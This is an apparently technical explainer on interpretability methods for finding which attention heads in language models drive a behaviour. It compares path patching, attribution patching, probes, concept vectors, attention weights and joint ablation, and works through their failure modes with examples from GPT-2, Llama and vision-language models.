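Ordinary patching shows that a head matters but not which later components pass its effect on. Suppose head A affects the answer and head B reads from A. A's whole effect might run through B, or A might affect the answer directly while B only amplifies it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching whole components doesn't distinguish the two cases.

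*Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced for their study of GPT-2 small, changes what one chosen receiver gets from a head and leaves the head's other routes alone. It takes four forward passes:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the contrasting prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sending head's output from step 2, and hold all other heads at their outputs from step 1. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
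4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute. Measure the score.

The first two passes are reused for every sending head, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small against one receiver takes at most 290 passes. The number is usually smaller because only heads in earlier layers can affect the receiver.

The receiver can be a single input to a head, such as the input to its query. A head computes its attention weights by comparing a *query* vector from its own position with a *key* vector from each position it can attend to. One can patch only the input to the query to find which earlier heads influence it. If the receiver is the final residual stream, path patching measures a direct effect on the logits. This includes slightly more than direct logit attribution does, because the MLP layers recompute in step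 3 and the effect can pass through them.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits of GPT-2 small. Their account is still the standard example of tracing a behaviour to particular heads, though the model is tiny by current standards. They first found a few heads in the last layers that affect the logits directly, then looked for heads that affect those heads, and so on. The 26 heads they identified, in seven groups, form a *circuit*, a subset of the model's components that carries out the task.

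The table uses the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its last column shows the result of mean-ablating all heads outside the circuit and then ablating the group being tested. The intact circuit scored 2.62 in these runs.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do | Score without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Record that the preceding word was "John" | 1.31 |
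| Duplicate token | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repeat | 0.60 |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Use the previous-token heads' record to signal the repeat | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" | 0.24 |
| Name mover | 3 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The final "to" | Attend to names and lower their logits | 4.07 |
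| Backup name mover | 8 | The final "to" | Copy the name if the name movers fail | – |

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with outputs from prompts in which the two names had exchanged roles. The score went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". These heads convey both which name is repeated and where it first appeared. Reversing only the position information lowered the score from 3.55 to −0.99, and reversing only the name information lowered it to 1.77.

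The name movers have the strongest positive direct effect on the logits, but ablating them has much less effect than ablating the S-inhibition heads. In the full model, removing all three name movers lowers the score by only 5%, because other heads compensate. Direct logit attribution and ablation would therefore give quite different estimates of these heads' importance.

Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the circuit, which corresponds to a score of 3.10. The runs behind the table gave 2.62, so the last column is more useful for comparing groups than for exact sizes.

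How concentrated this is depends on whether one counts heads or combinations of head and position. The 26 heads are 18% of the model's heads, but each acts at only one or two positions, so together they make up 1.1% of all such combinations. Single heads can also have modest effects. Ablating the first name mover alone lowered the circuit's score from 2.62 to 2.26, and some backup heads changed the score by only a few hundredths of a logit.

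The circuit contains only attention heads, and the MLP layers ran normally throughout the main experiments. In a separate test, ablating every MLP layer after the first reduced the score to −1.1. A limited set of heads therefore carries the information about names between positions, with help from MLP layers whose role Wang and colleagues left largely unexplored.

### How the method changes the answer

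Zhang and Nanda tested how much the list of important heads depends on how a researcher disrupts the prompt. In one task, GPT-2 small should complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. They disrupted the prompt either by replacing "45" with "01" or by adding random noise to the embedding of "45", then restored one head at a time. The table lists the heads that raised the score by an unusually large amount, with 9.1 meaning head 1 of layer 9, counting from zero.

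| Score | Heads found after replacing the token | Heads found after adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1, 10.4 |
| Probability | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |

When the score is the logit difference, three of the five heads are in both lists, so Zhang and Nanda overstate the difference when they describe the two sets as mostly disjoint. The noise results are still hard to trust. With noise, head 6.1 helps the model when the measure is probability but harms it when the measure is the logit difference. Token replacement found four heads that earlier studies of the task had also identified by more elaborate methods, and noise scored by the logit difference missed two of them.

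Noise damages the name movers' attention, which also limits how much patching can restore. On the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda restored all four S-inhibition heads at once. This recovered the whole normalised logit difference (1.04) when the prompt had been corrupted by swapping a name, but only 0.49 when it had been corrupted with noise.

Some heads turn up whatever the method. Zhang and Nanda combined the two kinds of disruption with three scores on a task in which a four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function. Two heads in the last layer appeared in all six resulting lists of important heads, and earlier work had identified them as the heads that move the answer to the position where the model predicts it. Such agreement is better evidence that a head matters than a large effect under one method.

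The choice between zero and mean ablation can matter just as much. Mean-ablating a head that writes the same vector on every prompt changes nothing, but zeroing it may have a large effect if later layers rely on that vector. An informal 2026 experiment on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B found a similar disagreement between the two methods. It measured how strongly each head drives an internal feature that responds when a word occurs for the second time. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activity by 57%, while zeroing the head that mattered most for the task cut it by 12%. Replacing head 3's output with its mean raised the activity by 7%, and no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14% under mean ablation.

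Zero ablation gave concentrated scores with one head clearly highest, while mean ablation gave similar scores across heads. Similar scores could mean that many heads each contribute a little or that several heads can each produce the behaviour alone, and ablating heads one at a time can't distinguish these cases.

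## Faster rankings from gradients, probes and attention weights

Exact activation patching of 1,024 heads on 100 pairs of prompts takes 102,600 forward passes. Measuring each of 50 token positions separately raises the total to about 5.1 million. Gradients can estimate all of these effects from 300 passes. Probes, concept vectors and attention weights need even less computation, but they don't measure the effect of changing a head.

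### A linear estimate of patching

*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces the patching experiment with a calculation. Near the original run, the score is roughly a linear function of a head's output, so a first-order Taylor expansion predicts what patching would do:

$$s(x;\ a_h \leftarrow a_h(x')) \approx s(x) + \big(a_h(x') - a_h(x)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_h}\Big|_{x}$$

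The second term, the estimated effect, is the dot product of the score's gradient and the change in the head's output (replacement minus original). Suppose the output has only two entries, (0.5, −0.5) on the original prompt and (0.1, 0.3) on the contrasting one, and the gradient is (2, −1). The change is (−0.4, 0.8), so the estimate is −0.8 − 0.8 = −1.6, which means patching this head should lower the score by about 1.6.

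Each pair needs one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass. The backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer from the score, which gives the gradient for every head at every position. For 100 pairs, that is 200 forward and 100 backward passes, however many heads the model has.

The gradient accounts for every path from the head to the score, including paths through later layers, so the product estimates the head's total effect. If the later layers were held fixed, the gradient at the last position would reduce to $(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})/\sigma$, the vector used in direct logit attribution.

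Papers take the difference in either order. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, subtract the original output from the contrasting one and take the gradient on the original run. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, subtract the contrasting output from the original one and take the gradient on the contrasting run. If the score is a logit difference, a head that supports the behaviour gets a negative value from the first formula and a positive value from the second.

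The two formulas also estimate the results of different experiments, the first of corrupting a head and the second of restoring it. In the earlier example with two heads, where $s = \alpha A + \beta B + \gamma AB$, the slope in $A$ is $\alpha + \gamma$ at the original run and $\alpha$ at the contrasting run. These are exactly the effects of corrupting and restoring A. If either head alone is enough for the behaviour, the gradient on the original run is zero for both, so attribution patching misses them, as exact corruption does.

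In practice the two versions can still rank similar heads highest. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, ran both on models that take images and text. They used the strength of an internal feature for a spatial relation such as "on top of" as the score, and the top heads were largely the same.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

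A linear estimate fails where the model is strongly nonlinear. Kramár and colleagues identify two cases where it can give an important component a score near zero.

The first involves attention weights close to 0 or 1, which barely respond to small changes. If only one key's score changes, its weight follows a sigmoid curve. Suppose the key is at 5 on the curve's horizontal axis on the original prompt, where its weight is 0.993, and patching moves it to −1, where its weight is 0.269. The true change is −0.724, but the slope at 5 is only 0.0066, so the linear estimate is −6 × 0.0066 = −0.04. Using the gradient at −1 gives −1.18, which overestimates the size of the change.

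Kramár and colleagues found many such misses when they scored each head's queries, keys, values and outputs separately in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model. Their correction computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. In the example, it would use the true change of −0.724. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes per pair.

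The correction doesn't change the estimates for head outputs. When a researcher patches a head's output, that head's own attention has already been computed, but the attention of later heads may still be saturated. An S-inhibition head, which works by changing where the name movers attend, could therefore still get too low a score.

The second failure occurs when a head's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the score directly and later layers remove 0.9, leaving a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the amount removed by 10%, giving 0.99, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

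To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues use *GradDrop*, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to zero, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Suppose the model has 32 layers and the whole response runs through layer 20. Dropping layer 20 gives an estimate of 1.0, dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 30 gives 0.01. The formula divides by 31 instead of 32 to make up for the pass that removes the head itself, which gives 1.30/31, or 0.042. This is still below the true 0.1, but it is four times the uncorrected estimate and could move the head well up the ranking.

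Limited evidence suggests that cancellation causes these misses. Kramár and colleagues highlight three MLP neurons whose ranking GradDrop greatly improved. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

### AtP\* and the effects it may still miss

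Attribution patching with both corrections is called AtP\*. For 100 pairs and a 32-layer model, GradDrop adds as many as 3,200 backward passes, which brings AtP\* to just under 3,700 passes in total, far fewer than exact patching. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* mainly for single pairs of prompts. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt, so averaging over many pairs already reduces it. In that case, they suggest only the correction for queries and keys for attention heads.

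After ranking all the components by estimated effect, researchers patch the highest-ranked ones exactly, which exposes any that the estimate placed too high. Checking 50 heads on 100 pairs adds 5,000 forward passes. This doesn't catch heads that the estimate placed too low, because researchers don't patch those.

Kramár and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the size of any effect the ranking missed. They set aside the top-ranked components and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of patching subsets that contain it with the average effect of patching subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives the bound at a chosen confidence level. The calculation assumes that the effects of the patched components are roughly additive, which is doubtful for heads that can replace one another.

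The bound applies to each head separately. Even if it rules out missing any head with an effect above 0.01 logits, 900 missed heads could together contribute up to 9 logits. So the bound is good protection against missing one important head, but weak evidence against a diffuse profile.

### High agreement at the top of the ranking

Kramár and colleagues tested how well their method ranks components, but not how closely its estimated effects match the true ones. Pinier and colleagues checked both on Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads. The model saw three solved examples and then had to complete an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. The prompts used words in place of the letters. For contrast, the researchers made prompts with the pattern scrambled. For every head, they compared the gradient estimate with the effect of copying the head's average output on intact prompts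 into the scrambled ones.

| Comparison of estimated and exact effects | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | .983 |
| Spearman correlation | .60 |
| Overlap of the top 20 heads | 95% |
| Overlap of the top 50 heads | 90% |
| Overlap of the top 150 heads | 91% |

The Pearson correlation compares the sizes of the effects, so a few very large effects can dominate it. The Spearman correlation compares ranks, so swapping the heads ranked 3,000th and 4,000th counts as much as any other swap of heads 1,000 places apart, even if both heads have almost no effect.

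The Pearson and Spearman correlations between estimated and true effects can differ. Suppose ten heads have an effect of 1.0 each, and another 5,000 have effects scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each estimate equals the true effect plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 0.01. The Pearson correlation is then about .98 and the Spearman correlation about .69. Without the ten large heads, the Pearson correlation falls to .71, although the estimates for the remaining heads are exactly as accurate as before.

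The results from Llama are reassuring for finding the most important heads. The estimate found 19 of the top 20, and exact patching of the top few hundred would probably recover most of the others. But Pinier and colleagues warn that the complete rankings are not interchangeable and that they ran this check on only one model.

Judging whether a profile is diffuse is harder, because that depends on the combined contribution of thousands of low-ranked heads. Suppose 5,000 heads have no effect, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.001. If we add the signed estimates, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically within 0.07 of zero. If we add their absolute values, the total is about 4.0, so a behaviour that depends on a few heads would appear to have a long tail of small contributors. Kramár and colleagues average absolute values over prompt pairs, which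 makes sense when searching for important heads but creates this problem if the results are added across heads.

Saturated attention can cause the opposite error by pushing many estimates towards zero, so a diffuse profile may look concentrated. A researcher can check for both errors by patching a random sample of low-ranked heads exactly, which takes about 10,000 passes for 100 heads and 100 pairs. The average effect in the sample shows roughly how much the low-ranked heads contribute in total.

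### Linear probes on head outputs

A probe ranking trains a separate classifier on each head's output. If the property is whether a statement is true, the classifier estimates

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_h\cdot z_h + b_h)}}$$

where $z_h$ is the head's output vector, and $w_h$ and $b_h$ are fitted to labelled statements. The score of the head is the classifier's accuracy on statements it was not trained on. One forward pass per statement provides the outputs of all 1,024 heads, and each classifier has only 129 numbers to fit if $z_h$ has 128 entries. Inference-time intervention chose its heads this way.

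High probe accuracy doesn't show that later layers use the property. A head's output is a weighted sum of linear functions of the residual stream, so if the stream already contains the property at some position, many heads that attend there may pass it on. They can all score well even if the model uses only one of them, or none. A probe ranking can therefore look flat even when the behaviour depends on a few heads.

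Luck also affects the top of a probe ranking. If 1,024 heads all had a true accuracy of 80%, the best would score close to 90% on a test of 200 statements.

A probe can score perfectly even when a model has clearly lost ability. Pinier and colleagues zeroed 130 heads in Llama-3.1-70B that attend mainly to repeated symbols, which lowered accuracy on the pattern task from 70.5% to 65.0%. Zeroing 130 other heads from similar layers lowered it by 15 points. In both cases, a classifier trained on the outputs of 73 later heads still identified the pattern every time. The classifier used all 73 heads together, so this was not a test of ranking heads one by one.

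They also ranked heads by how consistently their outputs grouped prompts with the same pattern, whatever the language or answer format. Like a probe, this measures what a head represents without intervening on the model. They then zeroed heads in 17 models, starting from the top of this ranking. On average, accuracy fell by up to 20.7 percentage points more than when they removed random heads, with the largest gap at 19.5% of heads removed. With the attribution-patching ranking, the gap reached 42.6 points after removing only 12.5%. Heads that represent the pattern matter, but the ranking based on estimated effects found more important ones. The random heads were not matched by layer, so part of either gap could reflect which layers the heads are in.

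### Similarity to a concept vector

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, propose a ranking that requires no classifier. Their method, Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD), first represents a concept as a vector $v_c$ in the residual stream. This can be the average stream on prompts with the concept minus the average on prompts without it. It can also be a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. Each head's score is the average cosine similarity between its output and that vector over a set of prompts with the concept:

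$$c_h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{a_h(x)\cdot v_c}{\lVert a_h(x)\rVert\,\lVert v_c\rVert}$$

The method takes one forward pass per prompt. Su and colleagues then keep the top 3 to 10 heads, choosing the number by looking for a gap in the scores.

A high score shows that the head writes in the direction of the concept, but cosine similarity ignores how much it writes. If the concept vector is (1, 0), a head that writes (0.01, 0) scores 1.0 and a head that writes (3, 4) scores 0.6, even though the second contributes 300 times as much in the concept's direction. A head may also write the same vector on every prompt and score well without distinguishing the concept from anything else. Since the method looks for heads that write the concept itself, it can miss earlier heads that cause others to write it.

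Su and colleagues tested their selections by multiplying the heads' outputs by a constant. For the concept "French" in a version of Gemma 2 2B, they selected five of 208 heads, all in the later layers. Reversing the sign of their outputs reduced the share of French questions answered in French from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering with the autoencoder direction reduced it to 3.98% at best. This is strong evidence that the five heads can control the output language, though only a comparison with other late heads would show how much the ranking contributed.

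The result for "reasoning" is much weaker. The concept vector came from 100 grade-school maths problems with nothing subtracted, so it also contained whatever those prompts share with ordinary text. Amplifying the top five heads raised accuracy on the same benchmark from 84.61% to 85.44% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (about 11 of its 1,319 questions) and from 54.36% to 56.71% in Gemma 7B. Su and colleagues chose the amplification strength by searching over several values, which makes small gains easier to find.

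*Head Pursuit* (2025) uses the model's final decoding layer to rank heads by their relevance to a concept. Editing as few as 1% of the heads it selected could reliably suppress or strengthen the concept in the output. Here too, the evidence that the heads affect the output comes from the edit, not from the ranking used to choose them.

### Attention weights

The simplest method ranks heads by how much attention they pay to the relevant part of the prompt. This shows where a head draws information from, but not what information it carries over or whether later layers use it. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, it has to attend somewhere even when it does nothing useful. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an *attention sink*.

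Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, compared two ways of ranking heads by their attention in three audio models. Each recording contained six speakers, and the prompt asked what one of them talked about. The first ranking used *attention mass*, the share of a head's attention that falls on the speaker the prompt asks about. The second used *selectivity*, which divides that share by the head's attention to all six speakers.

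Suppose one head gives each of six speakers 10% of its attention, whatever the question. Another head's attention depends on the question, with 5% going to the speaker the question is about and 0.2% to each of the other five. The first head gives that speaker twice as much attention, but its selectivity is 0.17, compared with 0.83 for the second.

Das selected the top 100 heads from each ranking and pushed their attention towards a chosen speaker, to see whether the model would then describe that speaker.

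| Model | Heads shared by the two top 100s | Success with mass-ranked heads | Success with selectivity-ranked heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 64.7% | 98.3% |
| SALMONN | 37 | 80.7% | 90.7% |
| Ultravox | 4 | 1.7% | 99.0% |

In Ultravox, the mass-ranked heads did worse than the 8.0% achieved with no intervention, and on 69.7% of trials the description didn't match any of the speakers. The difference between the two rankings may come partly from depth, because the mass-ranked heads were in layer 6 on average, the selectivity-ranked heads were around layer 23, and Das had no random heads from the early layers for comparison. Das also ran all three models at reduced numerical precision, which could have altered the rankings.

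Attention mass was still useful in the other two audio models, where it did far better than a random set of 100 heads. In Ultravox, weighting attention by the size of the vector each head writes raised its success from 1.7% to 20.3%. So part of the problem was that some heads attend strongly but write little, though most of the gap remained.

Even attention to exactly the right token can have little effect. In the pattern task, Pinier and colleagues found many heads that favour the symbol that appears only once, which is often the correct answer. Zeroing 800 of these heads in Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while zeroing 800 random heads typically lowered it below 50%. Other heads may have made up for some of the loss, but ranking heads by this attention pattern would have selected ones that matter less than average.

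The costs below are for 1,024 heads in a 32-layer model, with 100 prompts or pairs of prompts.

| Method | Cost | Kind of evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact activation patching | 102,600 forward passes | Measured effect of changing one head | Misses heads that can replace one another, or that only work together |
| Attribution patching | 200 forward and 100 backward passes | Estimated effect of changing one head | Saturated attention and cancelling effects |
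| AtP\* | Under 3,700 passes | Estimated effect, with a bound on missed heads | Many small missed effects can still add up |
| Linear probe | 100 forward passes and 1,024 small classifiers | The head's output contains the property | Later layers may not use it |
| Concept vector (SAMD) | 100 forward passes, plus any needed to build the vector | The head writes in the concept's direction | Ignores how much the head writes |
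| Attention mass | 100 forward passes for each region of interest | The head attends to the region | The head may attend there whatever the question, or write little |

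## Scoring heads together when they cover for one another

Removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small does little damage, because backup heads take over their function. Researchers call this *self-repair*. To measure the contributions it hides, they have to change several heads in the same run.

### How much later components make up for

The backup heads of the indirect-object circuit were the first known example. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues then found that ablating a whole layer on prompts about facts also causes later layers to compensate. Both results came from narrow sets of prompts, so they don't show how common the effect is on ordinary text.

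Rushing and Nanda tested this by ablating single heads on the kind of text the models had learned from. They define self-repair as the gap between the actual change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and we replace its output with one from unrelated text that adds nothing. If the rest of the model didn't respond, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

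They measured every head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens and repeated the experiment on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. On average, removing many of the heads in the later layers lowered the logit by less than their direct effect, but usually still lowered it. The results vary a lot between tokens. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token hardly predicts how far the logit will fall, and on some tokens the logit rises after the ablation. No fixed correction factor could therefore turn a head's ablation score into its "true" effect.

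The definition measures only net self-repair. In the earlier toy model, ablating head A lowered the score by 2.5, although A's direct effect was 1.0, because head C relied on A. The formula gives a self-repair of −1.5, which Rushing and Nanda would call downstream breakage. When ablating a head causes both breakage and repair, the two partly cancel, and the repair looks smaller than it is. The experiments also provide little evidence about heads such as the S-inhibition heads, which matter through their effect on other heads.

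Rushing and Nanda think circuit research can work despite this, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, and an important head still stands out after losing a good part of its measured effect. That is reasonable for a concentrated profile. In a diffuse one, neighbouring heads in the ranking differ by very little, so uneven repair could easily change the order.

### Normalisation, erasure and backup heads

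Part of the repair involves no other head at all. It comes from the rescaling before the unembedding. Ablating a head tends to make the residual-stream vector smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller factor and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ is the factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it, then with all later layers held fixed

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

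Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablating the head raises $S/S'$ to 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in the vector's size reduces the head's measured effect by more than a third.

Rushing and Nanda checked the direction of this change for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on about 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, 99% when they used the mean, and 100% when they used zero. Across models, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, and caution that it is a rough indication. Freezing the normalisation factor during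 the ablation removes this source of repair.

A second mechanism is *anti-erasure*. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later component that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Some of the backup behaviour in the indirect-object circuit works like this, because certain heads lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted.

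MLP neurons also compensate for ablated heads. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B and looked at the 11,008 neurons of the final MLP layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible change from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of tokens, so there is no small, fixed set of neurons to freeze.

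True backup heads are a third source. Rushing and Nanda copied the residual stream that the name movers read into the input of the backup heads, and the backup heads began to copy names. These heads also copy names on more general text, so they are active even in an intact model. One possible explanation is that many layers each correct the residual stream's current estimate of the answer, so later heads have nothing to add if an early head has already supplied what was missing. Rushing and Nanda call this the iterative inference hypothesis and present it as speculation, partly because some kinds of heads do not seem to have such backups.

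Only the third mechanism implies that another head should get a high attribution score. When normalisation causes the repair, there is no backup head to find, however many heads one ablates together.

### The arithmetic for two heads

The simplest way to score heads jointly is to remove random subsets of them many times, then fit a linear regression that predicts the model's score from which heads remained.

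Take the earlier OR case, where either head A or head B is enough, so removing one costs 0 and removing both costs 1. Now keep each head independently with probability $q$. In the runs that keep A, the score is always 1. In the runs that remove A, the score is 1 only if B is still there, so it averages $q$. Because the two choices are independent, the regression coefficient of A is the difference between these averages:

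$$\theta_A = 1 - q$$

If A and B are both needed, the runs that keep A average $q$ and the runs that remove it average 0, so $\theta_A = q$. With the earlier formula for two heads, $s = \alpha A + \beta B + \gamma AB$, both results are cases of

$$\theta_A = \alpha + \gamma q$$

At $q = 1$ this is the effect of removing A from the intact model, and at $q = 0$ it is the effect of restoring A when everything else has been removed. The regression gives a value between the two that depends on $q$.

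| How A and B combine | Cost of removing one | Cost of removing both | Coefficient of each at $q = 0.5$ | Coefficient of each at $q = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Keeping half the heads gives the same coefficients in all three cases. This divides the credit fairly but hides how the heads interact. Fitting the regression at two values of $q$ would show the interaction, because as more heads are missing, the coefficients of redundant heads rise and those of heads that depend on each other fall.

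Removing most heads helps a regression find substitutes, but it also makes chains of heads that work only together hard to find. If any one of four heads is enough, each head's coefficient is $(1-q)^3$, or 0.42 at $q = 0.25$, but if all four are needed, it is $q^3$, or 0.016.

The coefficients are not shares of the behaviour either. At $q = 0.25$, the two redundant heads each have a coefficient of 0.75 and the intercept is 0.0625, so the fitted line predicts a score of 1.56 for the intact model, whose actual score is 1.

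### Random subsets in vision-language models

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, used this kind of regression on ten models that answer questions about pictures. The models came from four families and had between 1 and 13 billion parameters. The task was to name the main object in a photograph in a single word, and each photograph had only one main object. For each model, the main experiments used 200 photographs on which its answer was correct.

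To ablate a head, Kim and colleagues replaced its keys and values at the image's token positions with their averages over 100 other images. The head could still use the text of the question but received nothing specific to the image. The score was the logit of the right answer minus the average logit over the vocabulary, rescaled so that it was 0 with every head ablated and 1 with none ablated.

When heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B were blocked one at a time, none of the 1,024 accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference in 80% of cases. Any flat single-head ranking like this could reflect many small contributions, or redundancy, where other heads compensate for the blocked one.

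For each image, Kim and colleagues then ran the model 10,000 times, blocking a new random 75% of the heads each time. They fitted the regression on 8,000 of these runs, with a penalty that discourages large coefficients, and tested it on the other 2,000. Averaged over images, it explained between 77% and 92% of the variance in the score, depending on the model, and 82% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

A fit this good is possible even when the heads interact strongly. With the two fully redundant heads above and $q = 0.25$, the regression explains 0.211 of the score's variance of 0.246, or 86%. Both heads rarely survive together at low $q$, so few runs show that the second one is superfluous.

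The better evidence of redundancy comes from comparing two counts. Kim and colleagues ranked the heads by coefficient and counted how many they had to unblock, starting with every head blocked, to raise the score above 0.8. They then counted how many they had to block in the intact model to push the score below 0.2. Blocking the behaviour took many more heads than reproducing it, and the gap widened in larger models. If the heads' effects simply added up, the two counts would be the same, because any set that supplies 80% of the score when kept would take away 80% when removed. We would expect the gap if either of two heads is enough, since keeping one reproduces the behaviour but stopping it requires blocking both.

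Both tests needed fewer heads with the regression's ranking than with a random order, a ranking by attention to the image or a ranking by single-head effects. This advantage held at ablation rates above 50%, while lower rates gave rankings that needed more heads. This matches the arithmetic for heads that substitute for one another, whose coefficients shrink towards zero as $q$ approaches 1.

Kim and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each image and tested the ranking on that image, so a small set of heads that works for one photograph may not work for another. Some heads mattered for nearly every image, and others only for some. Images with the same kind of object tended to have similar profiles, even across photographs, sketches and clip art. Rewording the question changed the coefficients little, and across nine alternative wordings their average cosine similarity with the original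 ones was 0.95. A head's attention to the image did not predict its coefficient, and in the LLaVA models many early heads attended strongly to the image without contributing much.

They also used the most important heads to find where the image information goes. Hardly any of it went to the words of the question. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, letting it reach only three tokens at the end of the prompt preserved 97.7% of the score those heads produced. They then ran a second regression, over image tokens, and found that the model used only some of the tokens covering the object, plus a few from the background.

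The design may not carry over directly to whole heads, because it blocked only the image information and left the rest of the computation in place. Removing a random 75% of a language model's heads would probably leave little worth measuring, since the models that Michel and colleagues pruned got sharply worse well before that point. For a text task, the nearest equivalent is to replace the outputs of the chosen heads with their outputs on a matched contrasting prompt, so that each head's output remains plausible.

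### Finding the backups of a known set

When a researcher already knows the main heads, random subsets are wasteful. It is enough to remove the main heads and see which others become more important. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this into a score. Let $P$ be the set of main heads and $u$ any other head. The score is

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ after } P) - \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ from the intact model})$$

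$\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of an ablation's effect. It is the variance of the changes in all the logits for each prompt, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities, then averaged over prompts. If an ablation adds the same amount to every logit, the variance is zero, as it should be, because the predictions don't change.

For example, suppose only "Mary" and "John" are possible and the intact model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If removing a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by $d$, the variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times d^2 = 0.09d^2$.

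| Head | Loss for "Mary" in the intact model | Loss after removing the name movers | $\mathcal{E}$ before | $\mathcal{E}$ after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup head | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0009 | 0.0900 | 0.0891 |
| Head that always helps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0 |
| Irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating heads in the intact model gives the backup head a score close to the irrelevant head's. If we measure only after removing the head it covers for, the backup scores as high as the head that always helps. The difference between these two scores distinguishes the backup from the other two heads.

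Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers of GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads, eight of which Wang and colleagues had identified as backups. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. In the first version of the paper, ranking by single-head ablation scored 0.33 and their method scored 0.91. In a revised version, the scores were 0.60 and 0.94. The best of the gradient methods they tested on the intact model, the GradDrop correction from AtP\*, went from 0.82 to 0.67 between versions. Their method's score changed little, but the size of its lead clearly depends on how one sets up the alternatives.

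Even at 0.94, the ranking mixes documented backups with other heads. In the revised results, four of the top eight heads are documented backups, and six of the eight documented backups are in the top 20.

The comparisons in the revised version suggest that most of the benefit comes from taking the difference between heads' scores before and after the removal, regardless of how importance is measured. Scoring heads only after the removal reached 0.76. Ordinary attribution patching reached 0.65 on the intact model, 0.77 after the removal, and 0.91 when Gong and colleagues subtracted one set of scores from the other. GradDrop with the same subtraction reached 0.94, matching the full method.

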